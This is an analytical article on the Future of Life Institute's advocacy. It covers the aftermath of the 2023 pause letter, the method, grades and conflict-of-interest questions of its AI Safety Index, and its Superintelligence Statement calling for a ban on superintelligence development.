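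The letter failed to bring about the pause it requested. But Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. His account is believable, even though he described this goal only after the letter had missed its stated one. Musk had predicted at the time that the leading developers would ignore the letter, and most of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees had signed without expecting a pause either.

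Within about a year of the letter, the US Senate had held hearings on AI, President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit. FLI and its leaders have listed most of these events when discussing the letter's effects, but the timing is weak evidence that the letter caused them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also alarmed politicians, and would have done so without FLI.

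The AI Act is the clearest example of a development that the letter did not start. FLI's six-month statement listed the EU's strengthening of its draft law first among developments since the letter, but when the letter appeared, the draft was nearly two years old and the argument over general-purpose models was well under way. The letter may have hardened some positions in the European Parliament. Tegmark also pointed to a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but a single poll cannot show that the letter changed anyone's mind.

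A few of the letter's effects are easier to trace. It caused a major public argument, in which Altman, Gates and many of the field's leading researchers had to take a position. FLI reported that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics. In October 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited FLI to share its views on regulation with a group of senators. FLI was already lobbying in Washington, but the letter's fame very likely helped it get the invitation. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the letter, thought it had also given cautious companies some cover and had probably slowed them down, though he admitted that this was impossible to know.

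The 2023 letter had appealed first to the labs and only then to governments. The experience led Aguirre to conclude by March 2024 that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside", and he addressed his demands to lawmakers. He called for independent audits, legal liability, regulators with real powers, and investment in narrower systems that people could control. In the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, FLI went further and asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

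## Grading the companies and calling for a ban, 2024 to 2026

Since the pause letter, FLI has pressed AI companies in two new ways. In December 2024 it launched the AI Safety Index, a recurring report in which outside reviewers grade the companies on safety. In October 2025 it published the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Two of FLI's five directors have ties to companies that the index grades, so it matters how FLI produces the grades and who can influence them.

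### How the index works

FLI thinks competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety. It hopes to counter this by making their safety practices easy to compare, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Sabina Nong, FLI's AI safety investigator, leads the research on the companies (Future of Life Institute, *Sabina Nong*). She previously worked at Stanford on AI governance and geopolitical competition. Tegmark usually presents the results to the press.

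The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. FLI chose them mainly by how capable their models were, using the 11 April rankings from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. It also considered whether each company was still investing in frontier AI, and it wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. This regional rule is probably why FLI added the French company Mistral. The Chinese company DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily in research.

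FLI then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, which are specific questions about a company's conduct. It had used 35 of them in the previous edition, and the two new ones cover how companies respond to serious safety incidents and how they let armed forces use their AI. Other groups did some of the work, including the nonprofit SaferAI, which supplied the indicators for judging companies' safety frameworks. These frameworks are documents that set out how companies will manage dangerous capabilities.

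Most of the evidence comes from public sources such as technical reports, company policies, test results and news stories. FLI also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions on matters they rarely disclose, including whistleblower protection and internal use of new models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government regulates them differently, so the reviewers also received a summary of Chinese law.

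On 3 June FLI sent all this to seven reviewers: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. Five are professors who work on AI, Trager directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Revanur runs the campaign group Encode. The reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. They graded against a fixed standard, so in principle every company could pass or fail.

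### How Anthropic got a C+

FLI averages the reviewers' marks in each of six domains, then averages the six domain scores.

| Domain | Indicators | Grade | Points for that grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |

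The points in the last column average 2.55, but Anthropic's published score is 2.66. The difference comes from rounding. FLI averages the exact domain scores and seems to round down when it turns a score into a letter. That is why 2.66 became a C+, although it is much closer to the 2.7 needed for a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 narrowly missed a C+ in the same way, and the 0.65 of Musk's company xAI narrowly missed a D-. (The text of the same edition gives OpenAI a C+ at one point, which looks like a slip.)

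Anthropic did best on information sharing. It was the only company to publish both a description of how its models should behave and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. It did worst on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. One reviewer called its plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

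Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic would have got a B-. All six domains count equally, so including this one lowers the grade of every leading company. FLI acknowledges that the main governance frameworks do not explicitly cover existential risk strategy. Grading existential safety is reasonable given FLI's mission, but readers who care mostly about present harms will learn more from the domain grades than from the overall grade.

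### Whether the grades have improved

The first edition graded six companies. United Nations University reported the grades of five of them, all of which FLI has graded ever since.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |

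The three leaders all have better grades than in 2024, but Anthropic's grade has barely changed since Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave it 2.64 in July of that year. Even the early rise is hard to interpret, because some of it could come from differences in the indicators and reviewers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) used 42 indicators, and only four of its seven reviewers also graded the July 2026 edition.

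The index has probably made some companies more open. Five of the eight companies graded in December 2025 answered the survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called this "a win for transparency". But xAI did not answer the next survey.

There is less sign that the index has made the companies more careful. In July 2026 the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to specified danger levels. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quoted Tegmark as saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". Any reputational pressure the index created was not enough to make the companies keep their promises.

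### Objections to the index

Google DeepMind told the Guardian in July 2025 that the index did not account for all its safety work. FLI largely accepts the general point. Companies control what they disclose, so a low grade may mean a company is careless or only that it is secretive. FLI also can't check most of what companies report about themselves, and it does not grade how well they protect their models from theft because they seldom publish the details.

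FLI lets companies fill gaps in the public evidence by answering a survey. Answering it is itself one of the ten information-sharing indicators, and endorsing FLI's own Superintelligence Statement is another. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, each would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade, too little to change the rankings much. But both indicators partly reward companies for cooperating with FLI, and the index would look more impartial without them.

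FLI picked reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". It seems to have meant conflicts involving the companies, because several reviewers have ties to FLI itself. Russell has advised FLI and won one of its grants, and FLI has funded Revanur's group. These ties don't give either of them a reason to favour one company over another, but they might make the panel harsher overall than a randomly chosen group of experts. Outsiders can't test this because FLI keeps each reviewer's marks confidential.

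### Two directors with ties to graded companies

Krakovna is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which FLI has graded in every edition.

Tallinn was one of Anthropic's first investors. Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021 while raising money for the new company, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language account of a Forbes article. Tallinn almost certainly still owns shares. On 19 November 2026 Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) put his assets at €15.5 billion, up from €10.3 billion a few months earlier. The Estonian business paper attributed the increase to Anthropic's IPO and expected his wealth to grow further if the share price rose once trading began. A director of FLI therefore has a large financial interest in the company that has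 come first in every edition of the index.

The Future of Life Institute answers that Tallinn is one of five directors and takes part in decisions "under the same conflict-of-interest policy as every other director". The institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) defines a potential conflict as any financial or professional interest that might influence a director's judgment, or might appear to. That definition is broad enough to cover both Tallinn and Krakovna.

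A director with a potential conflict of interest must tell the board, then leave while the others discuss and vote on whether the conflict is real. If they decide it is, the director must also leave for the final discussion and vote on the matter. If Tallinn and Krakovna both left, Aguirre and the two Tegmarks would decide.

This procedure works for contracts and salaries, which FLI mainly wrote it for. The board must ask whether a deal is fair and whether FLI could reasonably get a better one, and neither question makes much sense for a safety grade. The procedure also depends on the board or a committee making a decision, but the index's published method gives the board no role, so there may never be a vote for Tallinn or Krakovna to abstain from. The method's own conflict rule covers only the reviewers. So neither document clearly requires the two directors to stay out of the index, for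 example by not discussing the choice of indicators with the staff.

The grades give little reason to suspect that they have interfered. Anthropic has come first each time, but never with more than a C+. In July 2026 one reviewer wrote that its retreat on pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel criticised its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. xAI received a failing grade despite Musk's past support for FLI. Still, a rule keeping directors with such ties away from the index would be easy to write, and readers would not have to infer from the grades whether those directors had interfered.

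### The Superintelligence Statement

FLI uses the index to press companies to behave better while they build more powerful AI. It also organised the Superintelligence Statement, whose signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in.

Unlike the pause letter, the statement has no end date, but it doesn't cover most AI. It is only one sentence long, which made it easier for people with very different politics to sign. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. By the end of 2025 it had more than 100,000 signatures, several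 times as many as the pause letter.

FLI published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside it, in which 64% wanted no development of superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe, and only 5% wanted development as fast as possible. The 5% figure is more informative, because far more people should have chosen the fastest option if Americans were keen on the race to superintelligence. Waiting for proof of safety sounds sensible for any technology, so many people would probably choose that answer without having thought much about AI, and their answer wouldn't show what they would give up in order to wait.

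The obvious objection is that the conditions are vague. The statement does not define a broad consensus or name anyone to judge whether one exists, and strong public buy-in could mean anything from a favorable poll to a referendum. FLI has made much the same complaint about the companies. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that other leading developers in several countries stopped too, under terms that everyone could verify. FLI objected that these proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. It was right, but its own statement also does not define what would end the ban or who would decide.

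Russell, who signed the statement, told critics that it was not really a ban, only a demand for adequate safety measures. His reply is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition" in the text. Aguirre gave a better defence, telling NBC News that the companies had chosen this path and that almost nobody had asked the public whether it wanted to follow. This explains why the statement has a condition about public support, and a short text can raise that question without settling how to measure support.

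A ban would also be hard to enforce, since it would have to cover every country able to build such a system. Tegmark told the Associated Press that he sympathised with the companies' leaders, who felt unable to stop while others continued, and that the aim was to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in. That could plausibly lead to a national law, but it doesn't deal with China or with how anyone would check compliance. On both points Tegmark has to rely on his arguments for the pause letter, which have the same weaknesses here.

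### Campaigning to the public

In 2026 FLI put more effort into reaching people who don't follow AI policy. Its March newsletter announced a campaign called Protect What's Human, according to a copy of FLI's home page on Longterm Wiki. Other efforts that year included a meeting in New Orleans, a Pro-Human AI Declaration and advertising for it, and an assembly in Washington. Buterin criticised this political turn.

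In November 2026, the month of Anthropic's IPO, FLI's chair, Tegmark, signed a statement against the company. Tallinn, a fellow director, had become a billionaire partly through his investment in Anthropic. That investment has evidently not stopped Tegmark from criticising the company, but his signature doesn't show how the board would vote on FLI's own position on it.
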